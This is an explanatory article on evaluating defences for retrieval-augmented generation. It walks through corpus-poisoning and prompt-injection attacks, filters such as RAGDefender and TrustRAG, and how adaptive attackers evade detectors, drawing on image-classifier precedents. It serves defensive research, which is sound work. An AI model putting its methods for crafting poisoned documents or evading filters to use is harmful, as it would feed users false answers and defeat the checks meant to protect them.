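# How the security of RAG defences is evaluated: known attacks, adaptive attackers and proofs

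## Retrieval-augmented generation, its attackers, and what a security claim says

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for material on a question, and a language model then answers from the results. Developers use RAG because a model's own knowledge has gaps and ends at its training date, and because adding a document is easier than retraining. But RAG also creates a new opening for attackers, because anyone who can write to the collection can influence the answers without touching the model. Research on the problem has grown fast. For *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 135 works that appeared up to April 2026, of which 64 mainly present attacks and 56 mainly present defences.

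Each of those defences is claimed to work, but the evidence differs. Some authors run published attacks and report that the attacks fail. Others build an attack against their own design, prove a bound that holds for every attack of a given size, or design the system so that document text cannot influence the decision it might otherwise corrupt. The value of each kind of evidence depends on what is claimed and which attackers the claim covers.

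### The pipeline

A RAG system has a store of documents, a retriever and a generator. The store may hold millions of short texts. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The retriever converts the question and each text into a vector (an embedding), scores each text by how close its vector is to the question's, and returns the k highest-scoring texts (the top-k). The generator, a language model, receives those texts with the question and an instruction to answer from them.

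Suppose k is 5. Three of the five retrieved texts state that Sam Altman has led OpenAI since 2019, and the other two are about other companies, one of which states that Tim Cook became head of Apple in 2011. The model answers "Sam Altman". Nothing in this process checks whether a text is true. The retriever measures how closely a text resembles the question, and a false text can resemble it as closely as a true one. The generator then reads all five texts as a single input, so one bad text can change how the model interprets the other four.

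### Corpus poisoning

In corpus poisoning, the attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook", and plants documents in the store so that the system gives that answer. Zou and colleagues derived two conditions for success. A planted document must rank in the top-k for the target question, or the generator never receives it. It must also lead the generator to the false answer, which they checked by giving the document to a model as its only context. The conditions can conflict, because a text identical to the question would rank very high but assert nothing. They therefore built each document from two parts. The first secures retrieval, and the second, written by a language model, states the falsehood in ordinary prose. They used the target question itself as the first part when they had no access to the retriever, which later makes benchmarks harder to interpret. When they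 had access to the retriever's parameters, they optimised the first part mathematically.

They tested the attack on 100 factual questions from each of three standard datasets, with five planted documents per question in stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as generator and no access to the retriever, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Before the attack, it had answered 70%, 80% and 83% of them correctly. They also tested the two parts of the planted documents separately. On Natural Questions, the retrieval part alone filled the top five results but changed only 3% of answers, while the false claim alone took about half of those places and changed 69%. On HotpotQA, the false claim alone succeeded every time.

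Those generators are old, but the effect persists. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) planted the same released documents in the full Natural Questions store, with a different retriever and newer models, and measured 79% success against an undefended system.

In the five-document setting, the planted texts took 96% of the retrieved slots on Natural Questions. In the running example, this means the texts about Altman are mostly gone and the generator reads five texts that name Cook. A defence that only rearranges those five has no correct text to draw on. Xiang, Wu and colleagues note in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) that even a person could not answer correctly from the retrieved passages alone unless the useful ones outnumbered the malicious ones. CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*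 (2025), is more informative in this respect because it allows the attacker only one document per question, which leaves room for four honest ones.

Corpus poisoning differs from prompt injection, in which the planted text contains an instruction to the model. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misleading evidence from an "instruction-bearing payload". Both can arrive through the same store, and some defences address both. But a filter trained to recognise commands is unlikely to catch a fluent false sentence that contains no command. Zou and colleagues also ran an injection attack for comparison, including the target question in the planted text so that it would rank highly in retrieval. The attack succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions targets.

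### What a threat model has to state

A threat model specifies the conditions under which a defence is supposed to hold. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one there is often no experiment that could contradict the claim that the defence works. The paper is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier errs, but its division of threat models into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge also applies to RAG. A threat model for a poisoned store covers five things.

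An attacker may want the system to give a false answer or, as with the "blocker" documents studied in *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2025), no answer at all. The attacker may not know the question in advance. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 attack papers study attacks on unknown future questions or on records the attacker has yet to discover, while only 2 of the 56 defence papers address attacks of that scope.

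Attackers also differ in their write access to the document store. An attacker may be able to add documents, edit existing ones, or do either only under certain identities. Mohanty and colleagues assume an open or semi-open store, such as a wiki or a crawled corpus, and an attacker who can insert documents but cannot alter the retriever, the model or the defence. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 describe attacks that tamper with the store before retrieval.

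Papers count the attacker's documents at different points. Attack papers usually state how many documents the attacker inserts per question, while proofs usually limit k', the number that reach the top-k. If the attacker inserts five documents, k' may be anything from zero to five, and a guarantee for k' = 1 does not cover the case in which two reach the top-k.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the retriever and the model. A black-box attacker has no access to their internals and a white-box attacker does, but papers use these terms differently. In *PoisonedRAG*, "white-box" means access to the retriever's parameters only, and the attacker still cannot query the generator. Carlini and colleagues reserve the term for full knowledge of the system. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formally classifies adversaries by level of access, which is one way to make such labels comparable.

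The last item is the attacker's knowledge of the defence, which papers most easily confuse with the item before it. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and builds the attack to defeat it, while a non-adaptive attacker uses an attack that was fixed without regard to the defence. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns models that predict an environment and not RAG, distinguishes what the attacker knows from whether the strategy is fixed or adaptive. According to the paper, testing a fixed attack on a fixed defence cannot support a claim about an attacker who knows the defence or can iterate.

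There are published cases of all four combinations. Zou and colleagues tested a defence that rewords the question before retrieval, using documents they had made for the original wording. They made some of those documents with the white-box version of the attack, in which the attacker has the retriever's parameters, but did not adapt them to the defence. By contrast, Mohanty and colleagues' adaptive attacker did not use the retriever and kept the old false claims, but had read the first filter's specification and left out the one feature on which the filter's score depended.

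| Attacker | Access to retriever and model | Attack built for the defence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, black-box, against rewording | None | No | Success falls from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions |
| Zou and colleagues, white-box, against rewording | Retriever's parameters | No | Success falls from 97% to 93% on Natural Questions |
| Mohanty and colleagues, adaptive | None | Yes | All 500 tested documents pass the first filter |
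| Xiang and colleagues, assumed in the proof | Everything, including weights and store | Yes | The proof covers every attack within the limit on k' |

"Adaptive" has a second meaning, from cryptography, where an adaptive adversary chooses each query after seeing the replies to earlier ones. In RAG work on data theft, Tran and colleagues describe an attack that uses leaked fragments of a private store to compose the next query, and Xu and colleagues use "adaptive queries" in the same sense. Such an attacker may know nothing about any defence. Some work uses both vocabularies. For example, in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) encrypt the store, offer cryptographic-style proofs of confidentiality and integrity, and criticise heuristic defences as weak against adaptive attacks. Below, "adaptive" has the first meaning unless the cryptographic one is specified.

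### Kerckhoffs's principle

The standard view in security is that a defender should assume the attacker knows the design. Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, holds that a system must stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply it even to black-box threat models, where a defender may assume that the attacker lacks the model's weights but not that the defence algorithm will stay secret. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) uses this kind of threat model for RAG, with a black-box attacker who knows the filter's algorithm and thresholds.

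The principle does permit some secrets. Carlini and colleagues ask that a secret be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each question can meet both conditions, provided the attacker is assumed to know its distribution. A fixed filter threshold seems likely to fail the second. Kumar and Sahaym let their attacker use the system as an ordinary user and learn whether a planted document reached the generator, and with enough tries the attacker would be able to estimate the threshold from that feedback.

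### The measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. If a(q) is the system's answer to question q, w(q) the attacker's chosen answer and Q the set of targeted questions, then

ASR = (number of q in Q with a(q) = w(q)) / (number of questions in Q).

Evaluators need a rule for deciding whether two answers are equal. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output, so a reply that mentioned the false answer only to reject it would also count. When they checked the results by hand, the black-box attack's success rate on Natural Questions with GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

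A system with a low ASR may still fail to answer correctly, since it can refuse or give a wrong answer other than the attacker's. A system that refuses every question, for example, has an ASR of zero but is useless. ASR is therefore little help in judging whether a defence is worth having unless it is reported with robust accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly under attack, and clean accuracy, the same share without an attack.

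Defences that detect and remove documents need their own measures. The miss rate is the share of poisoned documents that the detector lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean documents that it blocks. Both depend on the detector's threshold, called its operating point. Lowering the threshold for suspicion reduces misses but increases false positives. Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, a question with five clean documents loses at least one of them 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵) if errors are independent. Some papers instead report the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned document as more suspicious than a random clean one. Because the AUROC isn't tied to a threshold, it doesn't show how many poisoned documents a deployed filter would let through.

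Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which someone has proved that the answer stays correct under every attack within a stated budget. Unlike the measures above, it does not come from running an attack.

### Proved, true and tested accuracy

A security claim is about true worst-case accuracy, which is the share of questions whose answers stay correct under every attack that the threat model permits. This share has a definite value once the set of questions, the threat model and the rule for what counts as correct are fixed.

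It is almost never possible to compute it. Xiang and colleagues note that the set of permitted attacks is infinite, since a planted passage can contain anything. But it can be bounded from both sides. If a sound proof covers a question, the answer does survive, so the questions with proofs are a subset of those that survive. If an answer survives every permitted attack, it also survives whichever ones a tester happened to run, so the survivors are in turn a subset of the questions still answered correctly in the test. Counting each set gives

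certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best attack yet found.

Xiang and colleagues report 38% certified accuracy and 71% clean accuracy for their defence, RobustRAG, on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events. The clean figure is an upper bound on accuracy under attack, because an attacker may always choose to do nothing, so the true accuracy under the stated attack budget lies between 38% and 71%. This range narrows as better proofs raise the lower bound and better attacks reduce the upper one. A defence with a low certified figure may still be strong, because the proof technique may fail to cover questions that are in fact safe.

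Tests give only an upper bound on a defence's accuracy under attack, so a failed attack proves little. The tested accuracy stays high, but the test doesn't show how far below it the true value lies. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, since one would have to show that no attack works. They add that existing attacks were tuned on existing defences and may fail against a new one only because they weren't tuned for it. More trials of the same kind do not help much. In their example, a system fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for it.

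In *PoisonedRAG*'s tests on MS MARCO with Llama-2-13B as the generator, the white-box attack succeeded on 74% of questions and the black-box attack on 91%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the white-box optimisation slightly disturbed the meaning of the texts. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including planting the same documents, so could have succeeded on at least 91% of questions. Someone who ran only the white-box attack, assuming it was the stronger test, would therefore have underestimated the white-box attacker by at least 17 points.

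A successful attack is a counterexample to a security claim, however many earlier attacks failed. The fixed documents of Zou and colleagues still succeeded on 87% of questions after rewording, so no adaptive version was needed to show that rewording is not enough. How many wrong answers an attack must cause depends on the claim. One wrong answer refutes a proof about that question, while a claim of at least 90% accuracy on 100 questions is refuted only when eleven go wrong. The attack must also stay within the stated threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand one planted document and an attacker defeats it with three, the claim still stands under the rule that Carlini and colleagues set for attack papers, though the result may be a good reason not to deploy the defence.

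## The case for testing against known attacks

Even if tests with published attacks give only an upper bound on accuracy, one can argue that they should come first and that a defender with limited time learns more from them than from anything else. The argument rests partly on who the attackers are and partly on how researchers compare defences.

### The argument from realistic attackers

An attacker who does no original research will probably start with a published method, and that is enough against an unprotected system. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, planted texts that instruct the model to give a false answer. This worked on 94% of their target questions from Natural Questions, without any access to the retriever. An attacker who succeeds that often has no reason to develop a better method until a defender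 blocks this one.

The attacker also probably seldom knows which defence is installed, though nobody in this literature seems to have counted real attackers. Someone who edits a public web page can't see which filter, if any, a company has put between its retriever and its model, and many systems with different filters may read the same page. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, mention a case in which ChatGPT retrieved compromised code from GitHub, at a cost of about $2,500. Whoever planted the code did not need to study a defence, although the source for the case is a social media post. Zhou and colleagues concede that a published defence can help adversaries design new attacks, but adapting an attack still takes effort, and researchers can measure how much.

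The number of documents an attacker must plant also matters. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) argue in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* that flooding a store with ten or a hundred false passages for every honest one is less practical than a subtle attack and easier to detect with ordinary monitoring. That seems right for subjects on which many good pages compete, but it is less convincing for obscure questions. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, five planted texts were enough to fill nearly all the results. How hard it is to control most of the results therefore depends on how much honest material the store holds on the question and who is allowed to write to it.

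Probably the strongest argument for testing against known attacks is that it lets readers compare defences. Under the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, Zhou and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 28% for RobustRAG, the defence by Xiang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues measured 31%, and Kim and colleagues 84%. These figures don't contradict each other, because the papers used different target questions and numbers of planted texts. But a reader who saw 28% for one defence in one paper and 31% for another defence in another could not tell which was better. Testing every defence with the same attacks on the same questions removes that problem. It also lets later papers compare new defences with older ones. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, still includes TrustRAG's first stage among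 its baselines.

### RAGDefender

Kim and colleagues' defence, RAGDefender, removes suspicious passages after retrieval and before the generator reads them. It needs no training and no extra language model calls. It relies on the fact that passages written to push one false answer to one question tend to resemble each other. On MS MARCO, the average cosine similarity (which is 1 for vectors that point the same way) was 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among benign ones.

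The first stage estimates how many of the retrieved passages are adversarial. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works as follows:

1. It sorts the passages into two clusters by repeatedly merging the most similar ones.
2. It picks out the five most important words in the retrieved set, using a standard weighting of word frequency called TF-IDF, and counts the passages that contain more than half of them.
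3. If that count is at most half of all the passages, it takes the size of the smaller cluster as its estimate, N. Otherwise it takes the size of the larger one.

When a question requires several passages, the honest passages cover different subjects and don't form a cluster, so RAGDefender uses a different method. It computes each passage's mean and median similarity to the others, then sets N to the number of passages that exceed the average for the whole set on both measures.

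The second stage decides which N passages to remove. RAGDefender selects the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs in the retrieved set, which is the number of pairs that N passages can form, or one pair if N is 1. It scores each passage by summing the squared similarities of the selected pairs that include it, then removes the N passages with the highest scores. Suppose the system retrieves seven passages, four of which name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. The clusters have four and three members, and the four Cook passages share the important words. Four is more than half of seven, so N is 4. The six most similar pairs are those among the Cook passages, so RAGDefender removes all four.

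A split into two clusters never leaves one of them empty, so N is at least 1 and the clustering version removes something even from a clean set of results. The harm seems small. Without an attack, Kim and colleagues found a 2% drop in accuracy with Gemini and no measurable change with their other models. A single planted passage is more worrying because it has no near-copy, so the most similar pair may well consist of two legitimate passages. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, and Vicuna-7B as the generator, the attack still succeeded 20% of the time. Kim and colleagues did not test CorruptRAG, which plants exactly one document.

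Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO against PoisonedRAG and two other published attacks, one that introduces typographical errors and one that adds misleading text written by a language model. In the Natural Questions tests, each question came with one passage that contained the answer and four irrelevant ones, and they added 5 to 30 planted passages. The correct answer was therefore always among the passages, whereas Zou and colleagues' attack had usually pushed it out of the results.

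With four planted passages for every benign one and GPT-4o as the generator, all three attacks had an ASR of 3%, and accuracy was between 73% and 75%. The same attacks had ASRs of 84%, 55% and 54% against RobustRAG, and about 30% each against Discern-and-Answer, which trains a detector for conflicting passages. The comparison is a little unfair to RobustRAG, which combines answers from separate passages and cannot be expected to work when four out of five are false.

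At this ratio, RAGDefender estimated an average of 21.4 adversarial passages when there were 20, and it detected 94% of them. If it removes as many passages as it estimates, it removes about 19 planted passages and two or three of the five benign ones. This does little damage as long as the passage with the answer remains.

RAGDefender also uses little compute and no graphics processor. It took 0.77 seconds per run on average, compared with 9.55 for RobustRAG, and was between 3 and 30 times faster depending on the generator.

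Kim and colleagues also tried to evade their own filter. On MS MARCO, with two planted passages for every benign one, they made the planted passages as dissimilar from each other as they could. This gave an ASR of 15%, compared with 4% to 10% for the ordinary attack at that ratio, depending on the generator. Substituting synonyms gave 12%, paraphrasing 8%, and a mixture of methods 13%. Evasion therefore helped the attacker slightly, but they leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work. Adding more planted passages helped more. On HotpotQA with LLaMA-7B, ASR rose from 8% with equal numbers of planted and benign passages to 82% with a hundred times as many planted ones. They also report that results may be inconsistent when the retriever returns more than ten passages.

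### TrustRAG

TrustRAG also begins by looking for planted documents that resemble each other. Its first stage splits the embeddings of the retrieved documents into two clusters using K-means, a standard algorithm that groups items around a fixed number of averages. It treats a tight cluster as suspect, but before removing the cluster, it checks how much wording the documents share, using a score called ROUGE-L. Planted documents usually share more wording with each other than with honest documents, so a low score suggests that the cluster contains at most one planted document. TrustRAG keeps a low-scoring cluster for its second stage.

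In the second stage, the language model first writes down information from its training that is relevant to the question. It compares this text with the remaining documents, groups the information that agrees, and discards what seems irrelevant or malicious. Finally, it chooses either its own text or the documents as the more reliable basis for an answer. The whole process takes roughly twice as long as undefended RAG.

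Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG on the same three datasets with Mistral-Nemo-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o. The attacks were PoisonedRAG, prompt injection, an attack that produces readable adversarial text, and the blocker documents of Shafran and colleagues. The results for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B show what each stage of TrustRAG contributes.

| Planted documents among the five retrieved | ASR, no defence | ASR, first stage only | ASR, both stages | Accuracy, both stages |
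|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% | 82% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% | 83% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% | 85% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% | 83% |

Clustering provides most of the protection against several planted documents but little against one, which has nothing to cluster with. In the last row, all five documents are false, yet the system answers 83% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the 82% it manages with no attack. Those answers must come from the model's own knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B answered 70% of the same questions with no documents, and writing out its knowledge first may have helped with the rest. So for these questions TrustRAG works largely by not depending on retrieval. That is a reasonable response to poisoned documents when the questions concern well-known facts, but it would be much less useful for a company's internal files or last week's news,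 which are the main reasons to use RAG.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the poisoned documents. In one test they removed the target question from the documents, and in another they had the documents written with more diverse meaning, logic and style. With Mistral-Nemo-12B on Natural Questions, the attack success rate stayed at or below 11% in both tests. However, TrustRAG failed to protect against edited poisoned documents in later experiments.

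### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is the fullest test of this kind. Seven of its thirteen attacks try to make the system give a particular false answer, three try to make it refuse a chosen question, and three try to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger phrase. The five basic datasets are Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO, SQuAD and BoolQ. For each dataset and kind of attack, the benchmark uses a fixed set of 100 target questions to which the system did not already give the attacker's answer. The retriever, Contriever, returned five texts, and GPT-4o-mini both generated the answers and judged them.

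Without a defence, the seven attacks that aim at a false answer succeeded on between 51% and 97% of the Natural Questions targets. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62%, far below the 97% that Zou and colleagues had reported. Zhang and colleagues could not rerun the original experiment because Google had withdrawn PaLM 2. But they found that success against the same system rose to 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote the poisoned text instead of GPT-4o-mini. They kept GPT-4o-mini partly because of the cost, which they put at about $10 for one run on Natural Questions, compared with $96 for GPT-4.1.

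The table gives ASR, then accuracy, for two attacks on Natural Questions. CorruptRAG here is the version that disguises its text as ordinary knowledge. The last column gives results on the large expanded version of the dataset.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | PoisonedRAG, large expanded set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 27% | 88% / 4% | 3% / 89% |
| Rewording the question | 62% / 25% | 83% / 4% | 4% / 86% |
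| InstructRAG | 57% / 39% | 62% / 37% | 4% / 94% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% / 39% | 69% / 23% | 3% / 97% |
| RobustRAG | 31% / 43% | 26% / 46% | 4% / 82% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% / 27% | 89% / 4% | 3% / 87% |
| Norm filter | 61% / 27% | 89% / 4% | 3% / 87% |
| TrustRAG | 5% / 68% | 4% / 70% | 3% / 73% |

Three defences made no real difference: the perplexity filter, which flags unnatural prose; the norm filter, which flags unusually long embedding vectors; and rewording. Known attacks are enough to rule out all three for this purpose, and ruling out weak defences is what tests with known attacks do best. InstructRAG has the model explain how the texts support its answer, and AstuteRAG combines the texts with the model's own knowledge. Both did little against attacks that cause false answers but much better against attacks that force refusals, reducing the ASR of one such attack from 87% to 0%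 and 1% respectively. TrustRAG was the only defence that worked against every attack, with an ASR of at most 11% on all five basic datasets.

Zhang and colleagues used the ten expanded datasets to test whether adding correct texts protects a system. For each target question, they added 5 correct texts to make a medium version of each dataset and 30 to make a large one. With no defence, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% in the medium version and 3% in the large one. CorruptRAG, whose texts are each written to work alone, remained more effective, at 50% and 20%, and still succeeded on 44% of the targets in the large version of MS MARCO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding relevant content to a store can passively improve its robustness.

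The expanded sets support the argument that competition from unpoisoned documents makes poisoning harder, but they don't show how much protection an ordinary, well-stocked document collection gives. GPT-4o-mini wrote the added texts, and each began with the target question so that it would rank highly, the same method black-box PoisonedRAG uses to get its texts retrieved. To do the same, a real defender would have to know which questions an attacker had chosen.

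They also show that TrustRAG can reduce accuracy without making an attack less successful. On the large version of Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's ASR is 3% with or without TrustRAG, but accuracy falls from 89% to 73% with it. On the large version of SQuAD, accuracy under the same attack falls from 89% to 53%. Zhang and colleagues found in TrustRAG's logs that the first stage often deleted every retrieved text, even when all of them were benign. On Natural Questions, it flagged 99% of the benign texts. The filter selects texts by similarity and can't check whether they are true. It probably flagged the benign texts because thirty correct texts written by one model, all opening with the same question, resemble each other just as planted ones do.

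### What a good score licenses

With Contriever returning five texts and GPT-4o-mini as the generator, thirteen existing attacks, none adapted to TrustRAG, succeeded on at most 11% of 100 selected questions from each of five public datasets. Even in this setup the figures are approximate, because five successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, if the questions are a random sample of similar ones. Zhang and colleagues ran each test five times, but repeating the same questions doesn't narrow that range. Sampling error could therefore explain a gap between 3% and 5%, but not the gap between TrustRAG's 5% and RobustRAG's 31%.

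Whether an attack works can depend on the set-up. Phantom, one of the trigger attacks, never succeeded on the basic datasets when the retriever compared texts by cosine similarity. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the dot product, which also takes the length of the vectors into account, it succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions. A defender who tested only with cosine similarity might credit a filter with stopping an attack that was failing anyway. A defence's effectiveness also depends on the rest of the pipeline. With six planted passages for every benign one, RAGDefender reduced PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 73% to 5% in the Self-RAG framework, but only from 89% to 62% in BlendedRAG.

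The results also depend on the models tested, which are now dated. Kim and colleagues used LLaMA-2 and Vicuna from 2023, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024. TrustRAG's three generators and GPT-4o-mini are also from 2024. Zhang and colleagues also ran the attacks without defences on ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, which were recent in early 2025 but now have successors. All ten were vulnerable, though Claude resisted markedly better than the others.

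Newer models could raise or lower the scores. A generator with more knowledge would help TrustRAG's second stage, and one that relies less on its retrieved documents might need less protection. But attackers can use newer models too, and using a better model to write the poisoned texts was enough to raise PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 84%.

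## The case for testing against attackers who know the defence

A defender who tests against published attacks has already seen them. For example, PoisonedRAG's black-box documents open with the target question and resemble each other, so a defender can design a filter to detect both features. Once the filter is in use, attackers can study it before deciding what to plant, so its security depends on how well it withstands the best attack designed against it.

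### The best reply

Let D be a defence, T the set of attacks that the threat model permits, and s(D, t, q) the probability that attack t makes the defended system give the attacker's answer to question q. Without randomness in the system, this probability is always 0 or 1. A test with one published attack t₀ measures

ASR against t₀ = average over q in Q of s(D, t₀, q),

while the attacker's best reply gives

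worst-case ASR = average over q in Q of [maximum over t in T of s(D, t, q)].

If attackers who adapt to a defence can also use the published attack, their best success rate is at least as high as that attack's. The gap between the two rates can change which defence looks better. Suppose a published attack succeeds on 5% of questions against filter A and 20% against filter B, while attackers who adapt can reach 60% against A and 25% against B. Filter A would look better on a benchmark that used only the published attack, but a defender who expects attackers to adapt should choose B.

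Nobody can try every attack in T, so testers approximate the maximum by running several. In a study of image classifiers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommend scoring each input by the attack that works best on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on questions 1 to 40 out of 100, and another on questions 31 to 70. Each has an ASR of 40%, but an attacker who uses the right one for each question succeeds on 70%. This assumes the attacker can find out which attack to use, for instance by asking the system the question or building a copy of the system from its published design.

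Defenders can revise a filter after an attack, but some users will already have received false answers by then, and attackers can study the revised filter too.

### The precedent from image classifiers

The evidence that adaptation matters comes mostly from research on adversarial examples. Around 2017, several groups had given up on classifying altered images correctly and tried to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors, which came from the first seven papers to propose any. They used handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and gave the attacker three levels of knowledge:

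- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the detector works and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters as well.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack. They evaded all ten with attacks tailored to each detector. Five detectors made the classifier no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets.

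One of the detectors was a second neural network trained to tell altered images from natural ones. It caught 98% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about it. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with an extra category, "adversarial", which scores highest whenever the detector flags an image. They then ran their usual attack on the combined function. Any image that this function placed in the attacker's chosen category had fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image, measured as a distance, rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

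Another detector was harder to beat. It ran each image through the classifier 30 times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and flagged the image if the answers varied too much. The first attack tailored to it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner found that their attack's objective was poorly suited to their search method. When they searched for images that fooled many randomly reduced copies of the network at once, they succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported in good faith that the detector withstood an adaptive attacker.

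Attackers didn't need the detector's parameters either. They could train a substitute on different data, alter images to fool it, and use those images on the real detector. Against the randomised detector, this worked for 90% of the digits, and for 98% when the changes to the images were about 15% larger. Knowing the design was therefore nearly as useful as having the detector itself.

A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against white-box attackers but did not prove it. Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which shows how each small change to the image would affect the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, which left the attacker without a useful gradient but did not eliminate the images that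 fool the classifier. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, staying within the threat model set in each defence's paper.

Some of the designers had already tried to attack their own defences. Thermometer encoding converts the brightness of each pixel into a series of on-off steps, which a gradient can't pass through. Its designers wrote an attack for stepped inputs, and the classifier kept 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0% for changes of the same size. Another defence randomly resizes and pads each image, and its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimised over the whole range of random transformations and reduced its accuracy from 33% to 0%.

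In 2020 Tramèr and others broke thirteen more defences, as Mohanty and colleagues recount. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass language-model defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules).

The image results do not apply directly to RAG. An attacker who poisons a document store can write anything, while one who alters an image must keep it close to the original. However, the RAG attacker often has no access to the retriever or the model, so gradient-based methods, which are usually available to image attackers, matter less.

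The problem with detectors does carry over to RAG. Detectors look for features that existing attacks happen to have, and Carlini and Wagner found no known feature that altered images must have. Mohanty and colleagues argue similarly that a poisoned document's only defect may be that it is false, which no statistic of the text's surface measures. In their survey, Xu and colleagues find that many defences assume poisoned text will look unusual, while newer attacks produce text that fits the collection. But a RAG defender has evidence that an image detector lacks, such as who wrote a document and whether independent sources agree with it. An attacker may find this evidence harder to fake than a writing style.

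### An adaptive test for a RAG defence

These studies suggest that the defender should settle every stage, threshold and prompt of a RAG defence before testing begins, because Athalye and colleagues count an attack as adaptive only if someone builds it after the defence is fully specified. If the defender then raises a threshold to stop the attack, the tester has to start again with an attacker who knows the new threshold; otherwise the defender has only fitted the filter to one more known attack.

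The tester should then list what the attacker knows, since "white-box" and "black-box" are too vague. The list should cover the retriever, the generator, the filter's rule and thresholds, any randomness, and what the attacker learns from querying the system. Athalye and colleagues would give the attacker at least the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries.

Next, the tester identifies the quantity the defence bases its decision on. For example, RAGDefender and TrustRAG's first stage rely mainly on the similarity between retrieved passages. The attack should try to change that quantity. Generic variations such as synonyms or typing errors may leave it almost unchanged, and so barely test the defence's rule.

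Testers should try simple changes before optimisation. Mohanty and colleagues deliberately used a weak adaptive attacker that did no optimisation. They argue that practitioners learn more when such an attacker succeeds than when an expert with a large computer does, because the success doesn't depend on skill, equipment or access. But if the simple changes fail, the tester has learned little about stronger attackers and should go on to a systematic search.

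That search has to cover every stage at once. A planted document must evade the filters, rank in the top-k and change the generator's answer, and edits that help with one of these can hurt another. For example, a document that no longer repeats the question may pass the filter but drop out of the results, and a vaguer claim may look less suspicious but fail to change the answer. Carlini and Wagner's merged function is a good model because it rewards the attacker only for beating the classifier and the detector together. If a tester beats each stage with a different document, the results don't show whether any single document can beat them all.

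Before measuring ASR, the tester should check that the planted documents evade the filter. Without this check, a low ASR may mean that the filter worked, or it may only mean that the changes made to evade it caused the documents to rank badly or made their text unpersuasive. Counting the planted documents that remain after each stage separates these cases. Mohanty and colleagues made this check on TriShieldRAG's first filter before they measured the effect on the system's answers.

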